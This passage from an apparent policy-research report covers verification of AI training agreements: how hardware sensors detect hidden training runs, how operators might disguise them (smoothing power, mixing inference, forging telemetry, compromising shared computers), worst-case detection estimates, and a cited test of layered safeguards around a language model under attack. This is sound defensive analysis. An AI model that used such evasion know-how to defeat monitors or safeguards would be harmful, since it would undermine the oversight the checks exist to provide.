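A verifier cannot treat power-smoothing equipment as evidence of cheating, because operators have honest reasons to install it. Large rhythmic swings in demand can damage generators and destabilize the grid. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, judged the rack the best place for energy storage. NVIDIA has built storage into the power supply of its GB300 NVL72 system, and *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more.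 *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) calls rack-level storage "technically mature and effective." Racks with capacitors can smooth swings lasting from milliseconds to seconds, which covers a rhythm of about one round per second.

The verifier could put a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. This is simple if one large battery serves the building. If every rack has its own storage, the verifier would have to place meters much closer to the chips and would lose some of the advantage of measuring from outside.

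Software can also smooth the load. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a program that Meta ran on a cluster of 83,000 chips. The program fills the pauses with useless calculations, reducing performance by less than 3%, and they report that it "completely mitigated" the pulses from training. This resembles the filling strategy, which hid nothing from the tracker in the simulation.

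The two results may be compatible. Meta wanted swings small enough to be safe for the grid, whereas the tracker can detect a weak rhythm by adding evidence over several minutes. Meta's central monitoring system also reads critical equipment no more than once every three seconds, too slowly to show a one-second rhythm. Researchers could test the simulation by running the tracker on fast readings from a cluster like Meta's, with and without the smoothing.

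Real training may also be slower than the simulation assumed. In the production data of Choukse and colleagues, power swings repeated at intervals ranging from a second or less to tens of seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives one to ten seconds per round for large language models. The tracker searches only down to 0.3 rounds per second, so it might miss the basic rhythm of an undisguised run with rounds longer than about three seconds, though faster fluctuations within each round might still reveal the run.

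Kimpson and colleagues exclude such slow runs from their results, as well as training in which the chips do not work in step. A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer segments of the recording. An operator who slowed the rhythm on purpose would need larger batches, which waste computation beyond a certain size.

### Other work with the same rhythm

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to the simulated inference, which has no regular rhythm, but some legitimate workloads do have one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model but had a cycle similar to that of training, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts, a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, and a chip's own power controller. When the verifier used three more elaborate classifiers, each one labeled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

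If training and another load produce identical power readings, no classifier that uses only those readings can tell them apart. An alarm therefore shows only that something at the facility draws power in a pattern like that of training, and the verifier needs another method to find out what it is. If the agreement allows small training runs, the verifier also has to find out how large the run is, and total energy gives only a weak limit on that.

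The verifier could keep a list of each facility's known harmless rhythms and ignore alarms at those frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an operator who knew the list could then shift the hidden training run to one of those frequencies.

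## Estimating the worst case for one layer

A successful attack puts an upper bound on a layer's worst-case detection probability, because the evader could use the same strategy. However many attacks fail, they don't establish a lower bound, because the evader may know a strategy that works.

### What successful and failed attacks establish

One good strategy is enough to put an upper bound on the layer's worst-case detection probability, but the tester has to measure that strategy without bias. Suppose a tester tries 100 variants of a disguise 20 times each, on a layer that catches every variant half the time. By chance alone, the least-detected variant will probably be caught only four or five times, so the tester would report a detection rate of 20% or 25% instead of the true 50%. The tester should therefore use one set of trials to choose the best variant and a fresh set to measure it.

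A series of failed attacks provides evidence about further attacks of the same kind. By Kaur's calculation, if at least 1% of independent attempts would succeed, 299 attempts would produce a success at least 95% of the time. Much lower success rates are impractical to rule out this way. If the rate is either one in 100,000 or one in 200,000, even 100,000 failures in a row would not halve the odds in favor of the higher rate. But if the higher rate were correct, an evader who made 100,000 independent attempts on an exact copy would have a 63% chance of finding a variant that passes. A tester who can make only as many attempts as the evader therefore cannot rule out a weakness that the evader would probably find.

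A failed testing campaign is more informative when the attackers are better. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of sound systems, even five independent failures would reduce the odds by less than a factor of eight. A tester could use planted weaknesses to estimate the 90%, but has no equally simple way to estimate the 10%, because nobody can supply a layer known to be sound. The result is also a judgment about how likely the layer is to be weak, not a guaranteed detection probability.

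A guarantee requires either a proof that covers every strategy within some range or a complete list of the evader's options with a detection probability for each.

### Certified robustness

A classifier has certified robustness on a picture if someone has proved that it gives the same answer for every picture within a set distance of the original. The proof covers even attacks nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within that distance.

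A verification layer could have a similar guarantee. For example, its designers might define the alarm score so that changing the readings by 1% can never move the score by more than two points. If a training run scores ten points above the threshold, no disguise that changes its readings by less than 5% can prevent the alarm. If 80% of training runs have at least that margin, the layer's certified detection probability against such disguises is 80%.

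Such proofs usually reduce accuracy. To give more training runs a ten-point margin, the verifier would have to lower the threshold, which would cause more false alarms. For image classifiers, the loss of accuracy has been large. Tramèr cites a classifier that kept about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known attacks when attackers could change each pixel by four steps. The best classifier with proven robustness reached 39%.

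Tramèr also describes how to turn a certified classifier into a detector by rejecting any picture for which the proof fails. The detector catches every altered picture that is within the distance and would have fooled the classifier, but it also rejects honest pictures that the proof does not cover. With the 39% classifier, it would reject or mislabel up to 61% of honest pictures. A verifier could not use a layer with a false-alarm rate near that.

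The guarantee also covers only changes within the set distance. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the operator who varied the work in each round changed the whole pattern of the power readings, so a proof limited to 5% changes would not have covered that disguise. A proof can cover a much wider range of strategies, but it may then guarantee very little, as with the worst-case limit on hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from a facility's total energy use.

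### Choosing a check at random

The verifier can also get a guarantee from its own random choices, because it knows their probabilities without having to test anything. Consider a verifier who can afford only one of two checks, and an evader with only two strategies:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check 1 | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Always check 2 | 30% | 80% | 30% |
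| Check 1 with probability 5/12, otherwise check 2 | 55% | 55% | 55% |

If the evader knows which check the verifier always uses, the best fixed choice is check 2, which guarantees 30%. If the verifier instead uses check 1 with probability *p*, the detection probabilities are:

*d*(A) = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*

*d*(B) = 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

Raising *p* improves detection of A and worsens detection of B. The lower of the two detection probabilities is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 5/12, where both are 55%. The verifier can publish this value of *p* without weakening the guarantee, since the evader faces the same chance of detection with either strategy.

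No other way of choosing between the two checks can guarantee more than a 55% chance of detection, because an evader who flips a fair coin between A and B has a 55% chance of being caught whichever check is used. This is the average of 90% and 20% for check 1, and of 30% and 80% for check 2.

The evader must commit to a strategy before learning which check will run. An evader who finds out in time will use B against check 1 and A against check 2. The detection probability is then 5/12 × 20% + 7/12 × 30%, or about 26%, which is worse than always using check 2. The random scheme still beats always using check 2 if the evader's chance of learning the choice is below about 86%.

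The verifier therefore has to make the draw as late as possible and prevent the evader from reacting to it. This may be difficult in a data center. Inspectors who bring different equipment for each check reveal their choice on arrival, and an operator can pause a training run much faster than anyone can refill an empty container.

The 55% also depends on A and B being the evader's only options. If a third strategy gets past each check 90% of the time, the guarantee falls to 10%, however the verifier chooses between them.

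### Inspection games

This kind of reasoning comes from the study of inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party who may gain by breaking a rule. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a series of events. His examples included seismic events under a nuclear test ban, where inspectors must decide which tremors to investigate. Later in the 1960s, Michael Maschler studied an inspector who announces the inspection probabilities in advance and is bound by them.

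*Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. In an ordinary test the analyst assumes a particular alternative to the innocent explanation, but in an inspection game the violator chooses that alternative and can pick the one the test is least likely to detect.

A small example shows why timing matters. An inspector can make three inspections a year, a violation takes one month, and an inspection in that month always finds it. If the inspector picks three of the 12 months at random, an evader who must violate exactly once has a 25% chance of being caught. Watching for inspections before choosing a month does not lower this chance on average, because the remaining months become safer after each inspection but riskier after each month without one.

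An evader who is free not to violate can do better by waiting until after the third inspection. In 75% of years, this leaves at least one month in which to violate without any risk. The inspector could remove this opportunity by giving each month an independent 25% chance of inspection. There would still be three inspections a year on average, and no month would ever be safe, but the number would vary, and about 3% of years would have no inspections.

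Inspecting one party at random is sometimes worse than dividing effort between two. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* compares these policies, and the better one depends on how quickly detection improves with effort. Suppose ten days at a site give an 80% chance of finding a violation and five days give 60%. An inspector with ten days in total should spend five at each of two sites, which would catch a violator at either site 60% of the time. Spending all ten at a randomly chosen site would catch the violator only 40% of the time. If five days give just 20%, the random choice is better, because its detection rate is still 40%.

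Inspectors usually want to prevent violations, not just discover them. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal scheme as one that induces the inspected party to obey the rule. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, write an attacker's expected payoff as:

payoff = *r*(1 − *p*) − *f* × *p* − *c*

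Here *r* is the reward for success, *p* the detection probability, *f* the loss from being caught and *c* the value of the resources the attack uses. The attacker gains nothing on average once *p* reaches (*r* − *c*) ÷ (*r* + *f*). If *f* is four times *r* and *c* is zero, a detection probability above 20% is enough to deter a violation. But the verifier has to guess what the evader would gain and lose, and a state that believes it is racing for a decisive technology may value success far more than it fears exposure.

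### Sampling a store of nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards come close to having a complete list of the evader's options. A diverter can empty a few containers or take a little from many, and the glossary of the IAEA (2022) distinguishes three levels of defect that this can leave. An item with a gross defect has lost all or most of its declared material, one with a partial defect still contains some fraction of it, and one with a bias defect has lost only a small fraction. The agency calculates how many items to check as follows:

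*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up

*N* is the number of items, and β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. *D* is the smallest number of items the diverter could empty to obtain the amount of material inspectors want to be able to detect.

If a store holds 200 identical containers and this amount would fill four of them, then *D* = 4. The IAEA lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels of desired detection probability. To reach these levels in this store, inspectors would have to check 11, 32 and 88 containers respectively.

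These levels assume that inspectors recognize every falsified container they check, so the actual detection probability may be lower. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, deriving the detection probability also requires basic assumptions such as equal diversion (the diverter takes the same amount from each falsified item) and constant mass (all items hold the same amount).

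Now give the inspectors two invented instruments. The quick one always recognizes an empty container, recognizes a half-full one 50% of the time and a three-quarters-full one 5% of the time, and never notices that 2% is missing. The precise one always recognizes the first three and notices a 2% shortage 10% of the time. The diverter obtains the same total amount with each strategy in the table:

| Diverter's strategy | Quick instrument on all 88 | Quick on 61, precise on 27 |
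|---|---|---|
| Empty 4 containers | 90% | 90% |
| Take half from 8 | 86% | 94% |
| Take a quarter from 16 | 30% | 93% |
| Take 2% from all 200 | 0% | 94% |
| Lowest | 0% | 90% |

The diverter could defeat the first plan completely by taking 2% from each container, though an inspector who considered only empty containers would expect the plan to work 90% of the time. Using the precise instrument on 27 of the same 88 containers raises the minimum detection probability to 90%. A single measurement usually misses a 2% shortage, but when every container is short, the inspector has 27 chances to detect one. This assumes that the instrument's errors are independent.

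The IAEA's nested sampling plans similarly divide the sample among two or three methods and use as few of the most precise measurements as the chosen level allows. In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, researchers from the agency and US laboratories built a simulation to estimate the detection probabilities that inspections actually achieve, using realistic measurement errors and diversions of up to two significant quantities.

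Once the total amount is fixed, a diverter who takes the same share from each falsified container chooses only the size of that share. The inspector can calculate the detection probability for every possible share and report the lowest as a lower bound. This bound does not cover a diverter who takes different shares from different containers or tampers with the instruments. An operator hiding a training run can vary far more, including the model, the pace, the batch size and the other work on the chips, and nobody has found a comparably short list of options that covers all of it.

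### The worst attack type in biometric testing

Biometric systems recognize people by features such as fingerprints or faces, and attackers try to fool them with copies, such as a fake finger. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing whether a system detects such copies, has testers rate each type of attack separately. A type consists of copies made by the same method, such as fake fingerprints made of one material.

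The standard also defines a worst-case error rate for the detector as the rate for the "most successful" type within a given attack potential. Attack potential measures what an attacker can do with a certain level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The worst-case rate is therefore the highest error rate among the tested types that such an attacker could use, and subtracting it from 100% gives the lowest detection probability found among them.

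The introduction to the standard compares two systems. One catches nine of ten types of attack every time but never catches the tenth, so its average detection rate is 90%. The other catches 85% of attacks of each type. ISO/IEC considers the first system worse in a security analysis, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time. If something else prevented attackers from using that type, the first system would be better.

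The standard does not claim that this figure covers untested attacks. Fingerprint copies can vary in material, thickness, moisture, age and more, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of types. ISO/IEC warns that testers cannot assume that error rates measured on one set of copies apply to another, and that a different tester may get better or worse results with the same type. A tester can determine the lowest detection rate for the set tested, but this is only an upper bound on the system's worst-case detection rate.

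Khodabakhsh and Akhtar suggest a rough estimate of how a detector would handle unknown attacks: hold out each known attack type in turn and take the lowest detection rate. For Rahman and Tajdari's chip-telemetry detector, this rule would give 42.6% instead of the 92.2% average.

That figure is much better for planning than the average, but it is still not a lower bound. The next strategy may differ from the known ones more than they differ from each other, and the evader can search for such a strategy. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar put attacks designed around a detector's weaknesses in a separate category and assume that they make the detector useless.

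### Is the worst case always zero?

Critics of worst-case estimates can object that an evader with unlimited knowledge and resources will defeat any layer. Such an evader could forge every reading, or build a facility whose outside measurements match an honest one's, so the layer would raise an alarm no more often than at an honest site. If the worst-case detection probability is close to zero for every layer, it cannot help a verifier choose between layers or decide how much to rely on one.

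The objection is correct for an unrestricted evader. The solution is to state the worst case for an evader with specified knowledge and budget, at a specified false-alarm rate. Under the standard for biometric testing, testers do part of this by reporting the worst attack type within a given attack potential. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rates a smartcard attack by the time, expertise and equipment it takes, and by the attacker's knowledge of the product and access to it. A verifier could describe the simulated evader in the same terms.

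An upper bound found with a small budget also applies to evaders with larger budgets and at least the same knowledge and access, because they can use the same strategy. A lower bound proved against an evader with a large budget also applies to those with smaller budgets. Neither bound necessarily applies in the other direction.

A designer could also misuse these conditions by continuing to tighten the evader's budget until the detection probability looked acceptable. Besides fixing the threat model beforehand, the tester can report results for several budgets to show readers where the detection probability drops.

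Different kinds of evaders may also need separate estimates. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar describe dividing attackers into groups, such as low-budget and high-budget, and weighting each group's worst case by how common the group is. If an agreement covers 95 companies and five states, the weighted figure mostly describes the companies. The verifier should publish the figure for states separately, since a single hidden state project may be the violation the agreement most needs to prevent.

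The tester has to use the same false-alarm rate that the verifier will use in practice. If the parties later agree on a different rate, the threshold will change and the evader's best strategy may change with it, so the tester should repeat at least part of the search instead of only recalculating the old results.

### A model statement of results

The statement below uses invented figures for an invented layer, a sensor meant to detect training from the vibration of a data center's cooling pumps.

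| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Layer | Pump-vibration sensor, version 2.1, owned and sealed by the verifier |
| Violation | Undeclared training on at least half the site's chips for 30 days |
| False-alarm rate | 1% per site in 30 days (4 alarms in 400 honest periods) |
| Evader's knowledge | Full design and alarm threshold |
| Rehearsal | Exact copy that shows the score, 50,000 trials in simulation and 500 on equipment |
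| Budget | Twice the computation of undisguised training; 20 specialists for six months |
| Not covered | Tampering with the sensor or its messages; moving the training to another site |
| Search | Designers, an independent team and AI agents, March to August 2026 |
| Strength of the search | Attackers found three of four planted weaknesses |
| Static estimate | 96% (192 of 200 undisguised runs) |
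| Slowing the work | 88% caught; 10% more computation |
| Mixing in inference | 71% caught; 20% more computation |
| Changing the load pattern | 31% caught (62 of 200 fresh runs); 60% more computation |
| Upper bound on the worst case | 37% for the full budget; 76% if the evader can afford only 25% more computation |
| Lower bound on the worst case | None proved |
| Next review | After any change to the software, when better AI models become available, or by September 2027 |

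The upper bounds exceed the measured rates of 31% and 71% because they allow for sampling error at 95% confidence. The table names each class of strategy but omits the details an evader would need to copy it. The biometric standard similarly allows testers to redact sensitive information from reports for general circulation.

A negotiator could summarize the result in one sentence: "Against an evader who knows the design, can rehearse on an exact copy and can use twice the usual computation, the sensor detects 30 days of hidden training at most 37% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and no minimum detection rate has been established."

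## Combining layers against one cheater

An agreement would probably use several verification layers, because one layer may catch an evader who gets past another. Suppose the verifier responds to an alarm from any of three layers, which catch a violation with probabilities *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃. The usual formula is:

combined detection probability = 1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × (1 − *d*₃)

Each bracket is the chance that one layer misses the violation, and the product is the chance that all three miss it. Three layers that each catch 80% of violations would together catch 99.2%. The formula assumes the misses are independent, meaning a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more or less likely.

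### One plan faces every layer

An evader carries out the violation in one way, and every layer observes the same attempt. The verifier therefore has to apply the formula to each complete evasion strategy, or plan, and take the lowest result:

combined worst case = minimum over all plans *a* of 1 − (1 − *d*₁(*a*)) × (1 − *d*₂(*a*)) × (1 − *d*₃(*a*))

The table shows an invented example with three layers and four plans.

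| Plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | All three miss | Combined detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 30% | 0.35% | 99.65% |
| B | 30% | 95% | 90% | 0.35% | 99.65% |
| C | 90% | 30% | 95% | 0.35% | 99.65% |
| D | 40% | 50% | 30% | 21% | 79% |
| Each layer's average | 64% | 66% | 61% | 5% | 95% |
| Each layer's minimum | 30% | 30% | 30% | 34% | 66% |

The true worst case is plan D, with a 79% chance of detection. A verifier who combined the layers' averages would report about 95%, which implies that the evader has about a 5% chance of escape. The real chance is 21%, more than four times as high.

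Combining each layer's minimum detection probability gives about 66%, which is too pessimistic because no single plan achieves all three minima. Plan B is the hardest for layer 1 to detect, while plan C is the hardest for layer 2. The 66% would be a valid lower bound if the three minima were correct, but tests only provide upper bounds on them, so the actual detection probability could be below 66%.

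Plan D is easy to overlook because it isn't the best way to evade layer 1 or layer 2, and it only ties with plan A against layer 3. A tester who searched for the best strategy against each layer separately could find A, B and C and report 99.65%. The tester has to search against all the layers at once to find a plan that does moderately well against each.

Responding to every alarm also increases false alarms. If three layers each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is about 3%. To bring it back to 1%, the verifier would have to raise the thresholds, which would lower the detection probabilities in the table. If the verifier instead responded only when at least two layers raised an alarm, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.03%, but the layers would catch plan D only 35% of the time.

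### When layers miss together

The 79% figure holds only if misses are independent once the plan is fixed. They may not be, because a plan can include easy and hard cases that the tester has not separated. Suppose half the training runs under plan D are quiet, and each layer catches them 10% of the time. The other half are loud, and the layers catch them 70%, 90% and 50% of the time. The layers' average detection rates are still 40%, 50% and 30%, but the combined detection probability falls to 63%. An evader who can choose a quiet run faces only a 27% chance of detection, so the tester should treat quiet runs as a separate plan.

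Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers. If their chances of missing are *m*₁ and *m*₂, then:

chance that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the example with quiet and loud runs, ρ is about 0.5 for layers 1 and 2, so both miss 42% of the time instead of 30%. If the verifier knows nothing about how the misses are related, the only detection probability it can safely assume for plan D is the 50% that its best layer achieves alone.

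A shared point of failure can do more damage. Suppose all three layers send their readings through one computer, which loses them 10% of the time. Plan A's chance of escape rises from 0.35% to about 10%, and plan D's from 21% to 29%. Adding more layers that use the same computer cannot raise the detection probability above 90%. If the evader can make the computer fail, that is a fifth plan, and the layers may catch almost none of the violations that use it.

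Such a failure may go unnoticed. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-strategy and undisguised test windows containing prohibited training. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. If several sensors learned from the same corrupted recording session, they could all miss hidden training.

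Baker and colleagues describe their six proposed layers as "largely independent," but some of the layers depend on the same equipment or people. Network taps and analog sensors would probably both need trusted computers to analyze what they collect, so an evader who compromised those computers could weaken both layers. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews both rely on people who know about the violation, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. Independence is a design goal, and nobody has yet measured how far the layers achieve it.

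### What happened to combined defenses in machine learning

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defenses against altered images could make a strong one. In one experiment, they combined three published detectors and rejected an image if any detector raised an alarm. The attacker knew all three and searched for images that kept the highest alarm score below the threshold. Adding the detectors raised the average distance the attacker had to move a CIFAR-10 image to fool the classifier from 0.11 to 0.18, but the changes were still invisible.

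To find out why the combination helped so little, He and colleagues built images to fool one detector and tested them on the other two. The three detectors were a network that examined the image itself, a network by Metzen and colleagues that examined the classifier's internal values, and a statistical test on the classifier's last layer.

| Detector the attack was built for | Fooled the image network | Fooled the Metzen network | Fooled the statistical test |
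|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Statistical test | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The overlap depends on which detector the attacker starts with. Images built to fool the Metzen network also fooled the statistical test 92% of the time, whereas images built to fool the statistical test fooled the Metzen network only 18% of the time. A tester who tried only the second kind would conclude that the two detectors complemented each other well. An attacker who searches for images that fool both detectors at once doesn't have to rely on this overlap.

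Some researchers responded by combining more defenses. *ATHENA* (2020) proposed a large set of classifiers, each trained on differently transformed images, because two or three transformations were unlikely to stop every attack. A later defense also combined several earlier ideas, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reported that it had very little robustness.

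Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the combination formula more directly. They put seven safeguards around a language model and measured how often attackers could get it to comply with 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate model that judged requests and answers, cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. Most of the others had almost no effect, so the researchers also tested the other six together.

| Estimate or measurement for the six safeguards | Attack success |
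|---|---|
| Product of the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Requests that got past every safeguard in separate tests | 47% |
| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attack on the strongest safeguard alone | 65% |
| Attack with no safeguards | 74% |

The product is far too low because 26% of attacks failed even with no safeguards. Some requests were harder to get through, and the formula counts those failures again for each safeguard, as if the safeguard had caused them. Counting the requests that got past every safeguard avoids most of this error, but it still counts chance failures as protection, because repeated runs of the same attack succeeded on somewhat different requests. Based on the correlation Alotaibi and Ahmed measured between such runs, two runs with no safeguards would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, although each succeeds on about 74%.

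The safeguards also interfered with one another. Some changed the text or instructions that the others received. When the seven were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one. Combined, the safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone.

Passive sensors should not interfere with each other in this way. Timed challenges might change the readings of a current probe or power meter, because a GPU draws power while answering them. A verifier who wanted to use timed challenges with either sensor would need to test them together.

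How much even the strongest safeguard helped depended on the attack. A different attack method got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. These experiments concern text and images, so their percentages don't apply to sensors, but the same errors in the calculation could occur with any set of layers.

### Which AI sensors have the same weakness

Chip telemetry and the current probe both performed worst when the operator trained a small add-on to a model while mixing in inference. The facility meter performed worst when the operator varied the amount of work in each round. The table compares their results against both strategies.

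| Strategy | Chip telemetry | Current probe | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on training mixed with inference | 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Not tested |
| Varying the work in each round | At least 98% against a related strategy | Not tested | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day |

The telemetry and probe results in the table come from detectors that had not been trained on the strategy in question. The observation periods, the false-alarm rates and what the evaders knew also differ, so multiplying the miss rates across a row would not give a reliable combined miss rate.

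The table suggests that adding a facility meter to either chip-level sensor would help more than adding a second chip-level sensor. Both chip-level sensors are poor at detecting add-on training because its optimizer updates are so short. A case that hides the update from one may well hide it from the other, so their misses are unlikely to be independent. The meter relies on a different signal, a rhythm across many chips.

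The related strategy in the table changed how the operator grouped batches of data between updates. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 98% of it using telemetry, which suggests that telemetry might also catch the disguise that works best against the meter, although the two strategies differ. The current probe's performance is harder to predict because Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete update, and an operator who used much longer rounds could produce recordings without one.

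It is also unclear how the meter would respond to fine-tuning, which adapts finished models. Kimpson and colleagues treated small fine-tuning jobs as permitted background work, but did not test a facility that devoted most of its chips to a mixture of fine-tuning and inference. This mixture could disturb the rhythm that the meter detects, in which case one disguise might work against all three sensors.

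The best pair of layers also depends on the violation, since add-on training cannot be used to build a large new model. The hardened probe caught at least 99% of the training under the three other disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, while telemetry's weakest result without white-box access was 59%, against training that kept the GPU lightly loaded. If the agreement restricts only large new models, the two chip-level sensors may therefore complement each other better than they appear to in the table.

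If Kimpson's newer detector maintains its 99.9% against evaders who have studied it, the strategy hardest for the probe to catch may no longer be the one in the table. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU, so a verifier would still need to reduce false alarms before using it on thousands of chips.

Apparently no one has published a joint test of any two of these sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining the probe with other sensors but have not tried it. A tester could settle much of the question by recording all three sensors during the same disguised training runs and counting how often all three missed the same run. The tests should include plans that combine strategies, because Kimpson and colleagues tried their strategies only one at a time.

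Combining data from several sensors can also help before any of them raises an alarm. For example, Kimpson and colleagues set a much tighter limit on hidden work by combining the energy total with other checks and assumptions. The formula for separate alarms does not capture this benefit. If a check fails or an assumption is wrong, the limit rises again.

### Whether evasion costs add up

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader has to defeat every layer at once and that the cost of evasion is "cumulative across layers." They conclude that their telemetry results are a lower bound on what a layered system could achieve. The lower bound holds for any given plan if the readings are genuine and the thresholds stay the same, because another layer can only add alarms. This does not imply that the costs of evading the layers add up, which they did not test.

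A plan that evades two layers also evades each one separately. Its cost therefore has to satisfy:

cost of evading both ≥ the larger of the two separate costs

Suppose the least demanding disguise against one layer requires 40% more computation, and the least demanding against another requires 60% more. If the second disguise also works against the first layer, evading both requires only 60% more. If the evader needs both disguises and each multiplies the computation, the total is 1.4 × 1.6, or 2.24 times the original amount, an increase of 124%. If the disguises conflict, the evader may be unable to evade both layers with the computation available.

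He et al. provide some evidence on this point by testing a detector that compares the classifier's answers for an image, a copy with fewer shades of color, and a smoothed copy. The detector raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. The table shows how much the attacker had to change an image on average.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Fewer shades only | 3.86 | 0.95 |
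| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.60 |

On MNIST, reducing the shades added 2.48 to the distance and smoothing added 0.19. The combined detector added 3.38, more than their sum. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector was apparently easier to evade than shade reduction alone. But an image that passes the combined check should nearly always fool the reduced-shade version too, so the search against that version alone probably missed some closer images. These results don't support the idea that the effects of layers simply add up, or that extra layers are always useless.

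For AI training, the burden of evasion is most likely to build up when each layer requires a separate disguise and the disguises use the same scarce resource. The disguises tested with the current probe made training take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The best disguise against the facility meter required 93% more computation. If an operator needed one of each and the effects multiplied, training would take about 2.7 to 6.3 times as long on the same chips. This is only an illustration, because the researchers measured the two effects on different models and nobody has shown that the disguises work together.

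Other ways to evade a layer don't slow training. An operator who could forge chip telemetry wouldn't need to disguise the training run from that layer, and energy storage could hide the rhythm of its power use from a facility meter for the price of the equipment. Adding up the slowdowns expected from each layer would overstate the burden on such an operator.

A disguise can also make a violation easier to detect elsewhere. For example, it may require more engineers, any of whom could become a whistleblower. The evader then has to hide both the original violation and the side effects of the disguise.
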